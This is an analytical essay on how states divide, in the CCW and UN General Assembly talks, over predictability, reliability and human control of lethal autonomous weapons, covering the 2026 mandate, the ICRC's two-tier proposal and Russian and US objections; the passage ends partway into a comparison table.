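# How states divide on reliability and human control of autonomous weapons in the UN talks

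## The talks in Geneva and New York, and the terms in dispute

Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) are weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations since 2014, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, and since 2023 also in the General Assembly in New York. States in the Geneva talks agree that international humanitarian law (IHL) covers these weapons, but disagree about whether it is enough. IHL, the law of armed conflict, requires those who fight to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Most states want a new binding instrument, and many of them favour a "two-tier approach" that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Russia and the United States,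 among others, resist binding rules. Two narrower disputes underlie this one, about whether an international rule should require such weapons to be predictable and reliable, and about what human control of them means.

### A treaty that moves by consensus

The CCW is a framework to which states add bans and restrictions through protocols. Each protocol covers one kind of weapon and binds only the states that join it. There are five so far, and the newest, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is reputed to be the one that banned a weapon before anybody used it, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report.

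The parties decide by consensus. In practice, any one of them can block an agreement, and any agreement that does pass will probably reflect a low common denominator, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Even a state that would never join a protocol on autonomous weapons, and so would not be bound by it, can stop the other 127 from writing one within the convention. It can also object much earlier, to a meeting's agenda or the wording of a mandate.

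Deciding by consensus is more a matter of practice than of treaty text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reads Article 8 of the convention as letting a majority of parties convene a conference to negotiate. There is still a real argument for consensus. Japan told the UN in 2024 that rules on these weapons will be effective only if the states with advanced technology take part, and that making the rules by agreement is therefore essential.

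### From informal meetings to "elements of an instrument"

The CCW's parties first agreed to discuss LAWS in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party, at their review conference in December 2016. The group first met on 13–17 November 2017 and concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapon systems, including any future LAWS.

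Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists four policy options that the group was considering by 2018: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, or no new legal measures. Similar options appear in the group's reports for 2021 and 2022. The group could agree only on more general terms, and in 2019 it adopted 11 guiding principles that are non-binding and contain no prohibitions. Ten were carried over from 2018, and the new one is that human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with international law. The other ten include the principles that humans keep responsibility for decisions to use these weapons and that developers should assess risks during design and testing.

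The group's 2020 round ended in April 2021 without an agreed substantive report, and later that year it again failed to agree on conclusions. In December 2021 the parties asked it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). The November 2023 mandate went further and required the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". These elements would be building blocks for a document rather than a finished text, and the wording leaves open whether that document would be a treaty or a set of guidelines.

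The Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* notes that the mandate was also the group's first to run for three years, with a report due at the review conference at the end of 2026. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, organised the work around a "rolling text", a draft he revised between sessions. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

### Resolution 78/241

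While the parties in Geneva were settling that mandate, states also took up the subject in New York. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called on states to negotiate a treaty by 2026. In November the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the first Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, gives the committee vote as 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 22 December 2023 as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

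The resolution only asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical problems that LAWS raise, and on the role of humans in the use of force, and to report back the following year. It did not open a negotiation. It was significant because of the forum. The Assembly has 193 members and votes by majority, so no single state can keep a subject off its agenda or block a text. It can also take up questions of ethics and international security that fit awkwardly into a treaty about the conduct of war. The GGE continued its work in parallel.

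The Secretary-General's 2024 report, A/79/88, prints the submissions of states under their own names, among them a joint one from 22 Latin American and European countries, including Andorra and Venezuela. In its submission, Japan said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons with no human involvement, and that it preferred "effective rules" to legally binding ones. Because no state had to agree with another's wording, the report is a good guide to what each wanted but a poor one to what they would sign together.

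### The terms

The most widely used definition of LAWS comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (draft of 18 December 2025). It defines a LAWS as a system, built from one or more weapons and other technology, that can identify, select and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator" in any of those steps. A system is still a LAWS if an operator has set the parameters of the target. For example, a drone that a commander sends to search a valley and strike any missile launcher it finds is a LAWS, because the commander has described a kind of target and the drone picks the individual one. The group's final report of September 2026 leaves out cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, which would seem to exclude a self-steering missile that someone fires at a particular ship.

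A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human, who then decides whether to attack. It falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon because a person makes the decision, however little time they spend on it.

Predictability is how far people can foresee a system's behaviour and effects in the circumstances of its use. Reliability is how consistently the system performs as intended. Diplomats tend to list the two together, although a weapon can have one and lack the other. In 2021, for example, a group of ten states, quoted by Human Rights Watch (2021), wanted to prohibit systems lacking sufficient "predictability, foreseeability, reliability, oversight, or explainability".

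Suppose an army puts two target-recognition systems through 100 tests each. System A errs in 3, and the engineers could not have predicted from the weather, terrain or target which 3 those would be, or what the system would hit instead. System B errs in 20, always in fog, so it is less reliable than A but more predictable.

Now suppose that 25 of B's tests took place in fog, and that B failed in 80% of those and in none of the 75 clear ones. A commander who grounds B in fog then avoids every error found in the tests. (At the usual 95% confidence level, 75 tests without a failure are still compatible with a true error rate as high as about 4%.) A's commander can expect roughly 3 errors in 100 but can't predict when they will happen or whether A will hit a rock or a bus, so no similar order would prevent them. Even the 3% rate holds only while the battlefield resembles the test range.

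The choice of word therefore affects which systems a rule would allow. A reliability rule would set a maximum error rate, which A might meet but B, used in all weathers, would not. A predictability rule would allow use only in conditions that people understand. B would do well under that rule in clear weather, but it is doubtful whether A would meet it. The December 2025 draft contains neither word. It would prohibit the use of LAWS whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL", which is close to a predictability rule and sets no figure for reliability. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings, reported that some participants in consultations on the draft wanted to restore previously agreed language on predictability and reliability.

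Human control is the general term here for what various texts call "meaningful human control", "control and human judgment" or, in the rolling text, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The last phrase concedes that the right amount varies with the situation. It can't mean that a person approves every strike, since a weapon that needed such approval would not be a LAWS. The draft's measures show what it does mean:

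- a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks;
- no significant change to the mission's parameters by the system itself, including through machine learning during the mission;
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself.

Most of this control takes place before launch. Whether that deserves the name is a large part of what divides states.

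### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and had to decide what the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) should do next. According to Stop Killer Robots, more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, had said by August that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In late October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee in favour of moving to negotiations. The proposals before the conference differed on what the talks should produce and how quickly.

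| Proposal | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru | Draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding instrument | First version by end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted mandate | Instrument, legal status open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The seven were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They thought negotiators should settle the remaining issues during a negotiation, without another round of discussion first. All but Panama had also sponsored the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a follow-up to resolution 78/241, so largely the same governments were pressing in both Geneva and New York. Peru's slower version came from its ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair one of the conference's main committees. Magnus Løvold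 reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that Schialer had released the draft on 23 October. Løvold's newsletter, *Spoiler Alert*, comes from Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty.

France and Germany were among 50 states that called on 22 October for a strict negotiating mandate, but Britain was not, according to a Guardian story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). A joint working paper on the GGE's work, which the United Nations (2025) issued a year earlier for the parties' November 2025 meeting, also lists France and Germany but not Britain. States that supported a negotiating mandate didn't necessarily support the one-year deadline, which only about a dozen backed, by Løvold's count. The United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding text, arguing that states could revise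 such a text more easily and apply it at once.

Russia's objections began with procedure. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported, and the parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. The talks on the mandate ran through the night of Friday 20 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the text shrinking in stages. A "framework protocol" became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that states would presume to be a protocol, and then the presumption was dropped. At about 2:00 on Saturday, the proposal on screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions".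 By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, confirmed the change of verb, so it doesn't rest on advocates' accounts alone. He said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", though the report doesn't name them. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the Guardian, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), described an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections. A Swissinfo report excerpted by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, counts the United States among the other opponents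 of a specific negotiating mandate. The hour-by-hour sequence of drafts, however, depends on Løvold's account.

The UN's disarmament office has posted the adopted text, which will be numbered CCW/CONF.VII/11. According to 日本時事新聞, the mandate requires the Group of Governmental Experts to produce an instrument by consensus but does not prejudge its nature. The instrument is to specify which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems and how to implement them. The group must also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing, and recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the result as a binding protocol.

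The ICRC called the new mandate a missed opportunity and the Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward, and both are partly right. The verb, "elaborate", is the same as in the 2021 mandate, so there was no progress there, but what states are to elaborate has changed from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements" in 2023 and now to an instrument. A few hours after the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were dropped from the text, the conference's president, Thöni, still described a two-tier structure, telling reporters that the next two years should establish which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate.

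The group meets next on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties at their meeting on 10–12 November. The group's report is due in 2028. The group must adopt that report by consensus too, so any party that opposes a binding protocol can keep a recommendation for one out of the report.

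## The case for binding prohibitions and restrictions

Supporters of binding rules argue that IHL requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to make the judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions. A commander who fires an ordinary missile makes these judgements about a target they have chosen. A commander who uses an autonomous weapon has to make them before the weapon selects its targets, and has no basis for them if they can't foresee what it will do. Supporters conclude that unpredictability alone should make a weapon unlawful, and that only a treaty will get states to apply that test consistently.

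### From unpredictable to unlawful

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), makes the argument in the most detail. The ICRC treats each strike by such a weapon as an attack that begins when a human switches the system on. Nobody has to intervene after that, so the user must be satisfied at the start that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active.

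To respect distinction, the user of a weapon that hunts mobile radars must know that a radar will trigger it, and not a lorry of a similar shape. Proportionality requires the user to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and both depend on where and when the strike happens. Striking a radar beside a clinic, for example, could harm more civilians than striking the same radar in a field. A user who can't tell what might trigger the weapon, or what it would then do, can't make either judgement. The ICRC calls this "tantamount to blind firing". Customary law already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires, and the ICRC puts unpredictable weapons in that category. On this reasoning, such a weapon would be unlawful even if it made fewer mistakes than a soldier.

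Whether using a weapon is lawful can also depend on the circumstances. A weapon whose behaviour nobody could predict in normal use would be unlawful by nature. If a weapon behaves predictably in a desert but not in a town, using it in the desert could be lawful, but using it in the town would be an indiscriminate attack. System B, the earlier example that failed only in fog, is a weapon of this second kind.

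The ICRC says users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", though not perfectly. To do that, they have to understand its sensors, the risk of malfunction or enemy deception, and the "target profile", the general description (a shape, a heat or radar signature, a speed) that a target has to match. They don't need to know which tank the weapon will hit. The ICRC thinks this test would probably exclude systems whose functioning can change after launch through machine learning, as well as some swarms, whose behaviour users could know only as a set of probabilities.

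The argument about swarms seems weak, because gunners also work with probabilities. Shells scatter around the point they aim at, and that alone doesn't make artillery unlawful. A better argument is that gunners know how their shells scatter, whereas the probabilities for a swarm may hold only in the conditions where engineers tested it. Pakistan warned in 2025 that AI tested in one environment "may not perform reliably in completely different environments". But if predictability depends on evidence from testing, a well-tested swarm used in familiar conditions might be predictable enough.

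### What a treaty would add

Supporters of a treaty argue that even if unpredictable weapons are already unlawful, states need one because they disagree about what existing law requires. The ICRC gives examples. Belgium and France read a white flag as an intention to surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. Eleven states, including Britain, Germany and the United States, hold that military advantage should be judged over an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for strikes that form a single operation, such as several weapons sent against the radars of one air-defence system, but holds that unrelated strikes must each be proportionate. A government that defines "the whole" more broadly could weigh the gains from one strike against the civilian deaths in an unrelated one.

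Austria (2025) observed that states in the Geneva talks understand "control" and "predictability" in significantly different ways, and concluded that rules must specify how to achieve control. For now, the main safeguard is each state's legal review of its own new weapons. Pakistan's *Proposal for an international legal instrument on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2023) objects that such national measures are not harmonised and that nobody can verify them. Machine learning makes the reviews harder. The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if learning changes how it selects or attacks targets, so a weapon that learned in the field might need a new review after every mission.

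Supporters also want some rules that go beyond existing law, and opponents have objected that concepts such as human control are not in the text of IHL. Pakistan replied at the March 2026 session that states should ask whether the safeguards can meet 21st-century challenges, not whether the words have appeared in IHL before (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). That is a fair answer in a body whose convention provides for new protocols, but it means supporters can't present their whole programme as a clarification of existing law.

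### The ICRC's two tiers

The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that people design or use to target humans directly. It would allow the rest under these restrictions:

- they may attack only objects that are military "by nature";
- users must limit how long they operate, over what area and how many attacks they make;
- users may activate them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
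- a human must be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off, or, where that isn't feasible, they must destroy or disable themselves.

The case for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a person's legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers who surrender, or whose wounds leave them defenceless, are no longer lawful targets. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle from one preparing to fire it. Motive can matter as well. A civilian who steals weapons from a base is a lawful target during the theft if the aim is to help the enemy, but not if it is personal gain. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes to ban weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". This follows the approach to landmines, where most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 but left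 anti-vehicle mines legal. The proposed ban wouldn't protect a tank's crew, because the target is the vehicle.

The ICRC's example of a civilian bus that soldiers use for a while helps explain the restriction on targets. Under IHL, an object becomes a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. A bus taking soldiers to the front can qualify by its use. Suppose a commander activates a weapon at 8:00 to find that bus, the soldiers get off at 9:00, and by 10:00 the bus is carrying commuters again. Its shape, heat and speed haven't changed, so the weapon attacks it, even though the commander's judgement, correct at 8:00, is now wrong. Tanks, missiles, military radars and warships, by contrast, are very likely to be military objectives at both times.

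The weapon in this example attacks a bus that matches its target profile, as its user expected, so a ban on unpredictable weapons would not prevent the strike. The ICRC therefore also wants the restriction on targets. That restriction has a military drawback, though, because an army whose enemy moves around in civilian pickup trucks could not use autonomous weapons against those trucks.

Limiting the number of attacks lowers the chance that a mission will include an ordinary error. System A, from the earlier example, erred in 3% of its tests. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one is about 26% over 10 strikes and about 78% over 50. Shorter missions in smaller areas also make circumstances less likely to change between activation and strike.

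According to the ICRC, armies already keep to many of these limits. They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervising. The proposal is therefore less radical than it sounds, although loitering munitions (which circle an area until they find a target) and swarms are changing this practice. The December 2025 rolling text restricted LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, but the draft that states received before their last session in August 2026 omitted that restriction.

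### Where governments would draw the line

Several governments have proposed the same two-part structure but with different bans. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022) is the mainly Latin American version, sponsored by Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the same eleven states, with Colombia, Palestine and Peru, as sponsors of a further paper in 2023. Finland and six other European countries, including France, Germany and Norway, put forward their version in a *Working paper* (2022). China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides the weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable".

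| Proposal | What it would ban | Predictability and reliability |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Unpredictable systems; systems that target people | Unpredictability is a ground for a ban |
| Pakistan | Systems that fail any of six tests, one of them "human control over the decision to use force" | Bans effects that "cannot be adequately predicted, understood and explained"; other systems must be "reliable and predictable" in targeting |
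| Argentina and ten other states | Systems for attacks "outside meaningful human control" whose use also breaches IHL or public conscience | Neither word appears |
| Finland and six other states | Systems "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" | A restriction: humans must "evaluate the reliability and predictability of the system" |
| China | Systems with five features at once | Acceptable systems must be "reliable and manageable" |

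Pakistan's list is the closest to the ICRC's. It does not expressly ban targeting people, but it would limit the permitted weapons to targeting "objects which are military objectives by nature", which has much the same effect.

Human Rights Watch reported that in 2021 a group of ten states wanted to ban systems that lack sufficient predictability. Eight of those states sponsored the Latin American draft a year later, yet it surprisingly contains no such test. Under the ICRC's reasoning, the draft's ban on "inherently indiscriminate" systems might still cover unpredictable weapons. The draft also joins its two conditions with "and", so read literally it would permit a weapon outside meaningful human control as long as its use complied with IHL and public conscience. The drafters may not have intended this.

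The European proposal would ban very little that an army would want, since few commanders have any use for a weapon outside human control. Its restrictions matter more, because states would commit to use autonomous weapons only if humans had "sufficient assurance" that the weapons would "act in a foreseeable manner". Unpredictable weapons would therefore still be ruled out. But the paper leaves the legal form of these commitments open and refers to implementing them "at national level", where Austria and Pakistan expect standards to diverge.

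China's criteria for a ban are far stricter. It counts a weapon as unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without human control "during the entire process of executing a task", cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature resembles unpredictability, but it counts only in combination with the other four. The ICRC and Pakistan would probably ban a drone that learns during its mission but that an operator can switch off, whereas China would not count it as unacceptable. A weapon that nobody can recall, but that doesn't learn, fits neither of China's classes, because it lacks a feature of unacceptable weapons and humans must be able to suspend acceptable ones at any time. Reaching Critical Will reported that Canada had a different worry, that the emphasis on lethality might allow non-lethal weapons. China did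 suggest a legal instrument for its narrow ban, modeled on the blinding-laser protocol, but it would let each country decide on its own measures for everything else.

Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Norway have all defended predictability, though not always as a reason for a ban. Austria calls it a core element of control, and its *Revised working paper* would require constant reassessment of machine learning and datasets to preserve "meaningful human control". The other three gave their views at the September 2026 preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Brazil said that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, which is close to the ICRC's position. Ireland regretted that language on predictability, reliability and traceability had been removed from the group's final report.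 Norway did too, but added that states had yet to determine the limits of acceptable autonomy, and it wanted room for guidelines alongside binding rules.

Supporters have worked together despite these differences. All four, along with France, Germany and Pakistan, took part in Brazil and 43 other states' *Working paper* (2025), but China did not. The July 2026 draft also offered them a compromise. It would have banned the use of LAWS whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, and it listed the requirement for "adequately predictable and reliable" functions as a restriction. The September report contains neither provision.

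### Is "predictable" too vague to enforce?

None of these texts sets a threshold for predictability. They use words such as "adequately", "sufficient" and "reasonable". Every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable because it reacts to its surroundings, so a ban without a threshold would let each government declare its own weapons predictable.

Supporters can point out that IHL already depends on words like "excessive" and "feasible", which armies apply every day, but this is an awkward defence for people who want a treaty because states read IHL differently. A more promising reply is to turn predictability into limits that a treaty can state exactly. Narrowing a weapon's targets, area and operating time makes its effects easier to foresee, whatever software it runs. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which the ICRC cites as a possible model, takes a similar approach by exempting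 weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one can detect and engage a single target object and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Pakistan suggested a technical annex for autonomous weapons, and the Latin American draft allowed for one that states would update regularly.

Good drafting could remove much of the vagueness, but enforcement is harder. An inspector can count submunitions, whereas a time limit or a target profile may exist only in software that the owner can quickly change. Pakistan calls verification a key ingredient of binding rules, yet its proposal includes no inspections, and Argentina and ten other states rely mainly on annual reports and meetings. Such a treaty would give governments a common standard to argue from but would do less to detect violations.

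### A treaty without the main military powers

Singapore raised the other main objection at the September meeting. It said it shared the hope for binding rules, but a premature treaty would not be the "gold standard" the world needs. According to the United Nations transcript, it said the treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with significant capabilities in these weapons stayed out. Singapore was still open to a mandate for more detailed legal and technical work, and had written a paper on the options with Belgium, France and Germany. South Korea also stressed the importance of including all the major states.

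The Philippines took a different view from Singapore of the military powers' role. It said that autonomous weapons concern every country and that the discussion should not be mainly for the great military powers. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) goes further. It counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and urges willing states to proceed if others refuse. It says a majority of the CCW's parties could convene a negotiating conference, which would be open to all states, including those outside the convention. South Africa also wanted a negotiating mandate, but cautioned against moving the talks outside the convention because this could deepen the divisions.

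Both supporters and opponents of a binding treaty can cite past weapons bans. The ICRC credits the 1997 mine ban with a vast fall in the number of mine victims, even though some military powers refuse to give up their mines before potential adversaries do. It considers the bans on blinding lasers and, in 1868, on certain exploding bullets even more successful, because states agreed to them before anyone had fielded the weapons. Those two bans are becoming a weaker precedent for autonomous weapons, which Stop Killer Robots itself says have reached the battlefield in Ukraine. The mine ban is the closer parallel, but the strongest armies may find autonomous weapons harder to give up than mines.

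A treaty might still put some pressure on states that don't join. India, which favours further deliberation, told the September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies, a concern that would make little sense if norms had no effect on states that reject them. Singapore's objection is still strong if the aim is to restrain the armies with the most advanced systems, because a treaty cannot bind their states without consent. It is much weaker if the aim is to slow the spread of autonomous weapons to other armies and armed groups, a spread the ICRC also fears.

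## The case of Russia and the United States against new binding rules

Russia and the United States agree with supporters of a treaty that IHL governs autonomous weapons, but they don't think states need a new binding instrument to apply it. Russia sees no need for special restrictions and wants each state to decide how humans will control its weapons. The United States has been willing to write detailed common guidance, as long as it doesn't present good practice as a legal duty.

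### Russia: existing law and national discretion

Russia put its case briefly to the review conference's preparatory committee in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that international law is "fully applicable" to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing arguments for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions". It also said that autonomous weapons have big advantages, which can significantly reduce the negative impact of their use in the context of IHL. Human control matters, in Russia's view, but its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". (Software produces these transcripts, often from an interpreter's English, so quotations from them are approximate.)

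Russia has argued this way since the group first met. In its 2017 working paper, it called the lack of working samples the main problem in the discussion. In its 2019 paper, it argued that autonomous weapons could aim more accurately and avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state.

The 2017 argument is weaker now, because a rule would hardly be "preventive" if, as Stop Killer Robots reports, the weapons have already reached the battlefield in Ukraine. The argument about accuracy could well be right for some weapons, though Russia offered no data for it in September. But it mainly counts against a broad ban, since a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier should have little trouble meeting a reliability requirement. Russia itself proposed in the expert group on 2 September that states test weapons "to assess their performance", including in simulations, and said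 this would help to ensure reliability.

Russia objects more strongly to other states prescribing how it runs its armed forces. In that morning's debate, in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia wanted to delete a draft paragraph saying that states must have internal mechanisms to investigate incidents that may involve violations of IHL. It called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the paragraph let every state choose its own procedure and institution, and that customary law already requires states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations. Russia also wanted the draft to say that states "may" voluntarily adopt a list of measures on training and instructions, rather than that they "should".

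Some of Russia's requests were more about the tone of a rule than its content. For example, Russia asked for the text to say that certain weapons "must not be used" instead of "it is prohibited to use" them. Norway answered that the two phrases mean the same thing, but wanted to keep "prohibited" because it reflects the two-tier approach. Both governments were presumably thinking about the treaty that negotiators might later base on the text.

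Russia opposed a draft paragraph that would have barred states from making or transferring weapons that can't comply with international humanitarian law. It argued that states already have to review new weapons, so an unlawful one should never reach production, and that a separate ban would imply that the reviews don't work. Norway saw no contradiction, because the ban would set out what a state must do after a weapon failed its review. Türkiye and Israel also wanted the paragraph deleted, while South Korea wanted an exception for research and countermeasures. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed the paragraph the next day.

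### The United States: judgement and testing

US policy refers to judgement where most other governments refer to control. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US working paper explained this choice of word by arguing that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike has control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. By the same reasoning, a commander who carefully chooses the area, time and kind of target may exercise considerable judgement over a weapon that nobody steers.

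This is a fair criticism of rules that only require a human to approve each attack. The weakness of the American standard is the word "appropriate". The directive sets no minimum level of human judgment, because the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances. An outsider would therefore find it hard to show that the United States had ever fallen below the standard.

The directive is more specific about testing. A weapon must "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", including against an enemy who adapts to it. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

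These requirements are similar to the predictability clause that the United States opposed in Geneva. The main difference is that Washington can rewrite a directive on its own. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released it by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) from the Indian news agency IANS.

The United States has also proposed international text. In 2023 it submitted draft articles with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain. Their title referred to prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law". The articles would, for example, have banned weapons designed to attack civilians, or to cause civilian harm that would invariably be excessive. Supporters of a treaty also want both prohibitions and other measures, but the articles took both from law that already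 bound the sponsors, and few governments would have had to give up a weapon they were planning to build.

The United States raised the same concern with existing law throughout its comments on 2 September. It said that several paragraphs misstated IHL or went beyond the convention's scope. It objected to an "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system", because IHL contains no such rule, and suggested that states test weapons so that people can understand them and use them in compliance with the rules on attack. It also said the paragraph on investigations turned a good practice into an obligation, and asked for "should" instead of "must". In den Bosch replied that "must" is the right word where existing law applies.

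The ICRC and Ireland answered more broadly that the CCW exists partly to add to general IHL. They cited the convention's 1996 protocol on mines, which restates general rules in its early articles and adds specific restrictions in later ones. Russia and the United States have both joined that protocol, so neither can object in principle to a CCW text that goes further than IHL. Both can still argue that states understood mines in 1996 better than they understand autonomous weapons now.

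At the preparatory committee, the United States argued for more expert work. It asked for a multi-year mandate, more sessions each year, subgroups on legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. It wanted experts to settle, among other questions, how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new legal review. The second question is difficult because the draft required a review after changes with a "substantial impact", and New Zealand pointed out that a state may need a review to find out whether the impact is substantial.

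The need for more technical meetings doesn't mean that negotiations have to wait. Norway noted that experts had met alongside the negotiators of the protocol on explosive remnants of war in the early 2000s, and suggested doing so again. The United States had a good case for more technical meetings, but a weaker one for holding them under a mandate that leads only to a non-binding text.

### Where India, Israel and China agreed

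The most contested clause on 2 September was paragraph 39(c) of the July draft, about whether weapons should be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. India and Israel shared some of the American and Russian doubts, and China went further on one word. Their positions that morning were:

| State | "Predictable" | "Reliable" | "Traceable" and "explainable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Unacceptable without a definition | No objection | Unacceptable without definitions |
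| United States | Left out of its proposed wording | Kept, as something to test | Left out |
| China | Delete | Keep | Delete |
| Israel | Keep for a weapon's functions, with "sufficiently" | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Delete |
| India | Willing to work on it | Willing to work on it | Reservations |

Russia's complaint about unclear terms had some support from states that wanted to keep the clause. The United Arab Emirates said that predictability, traceability and explainability had no agreed technical or legal definition. Australia, according to United Nations records from that afternoon, described the difficulty of using words with separate technical meanings. Pakistan, however, had just defined predictability and reliability in plain terms. The objection is more convincing for "explainable" than for "predictable", because engineers disagree about how far anyone can explain a machine-learning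 system's output. Traceability and explainability matter after an attack, when investigators need to establish who was responsible.

The report that the group adopted on Friday contains no sentence asking states to test for reliability. Such a sentence had seemed achievable on Wednesday because none of the five had asked to delete "reliable".

Israel and the United States also opposed paragraph 32, the ban on using weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit, but for almost opposite reasons. The United States said it could work with the concepts of anticipating and limiting effects, but that existing prohibitions already covered such use. Israel said the ban would create a new standard. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacks whose effects an army cannot limit, but doesn't mention anticipating them. On Israel's reading, commanders must make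 a reasonable estimate of civilian harm from the information they have, and the unexpected often happens in battle.

Israel was right about the wording of Article 51. But a commander can't reasonably estimate the harm a weapon will cause without some idea of what it will do, and the draft only required users to anticipate effects "as required by IHL". An ordinary surprise in battle wouldn't breach that requirement. The American objection is more modest. The United States already accepts the rule, but it may oppose repeating it because a ban written specifically for autonomous weapons would invite other governments to apply it to particular American systems.

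### The clauses from draft to draft

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) objected that the December draft had dropped the predictability clause, which it quoted from an earlier version. That version was probably the draft of 12 May 2025, which the ICRC cites as the one before December's. The table tracks that clause and two others.

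| Text | Predictability and reliability | Ban on effects people can't anticipate | Human control |
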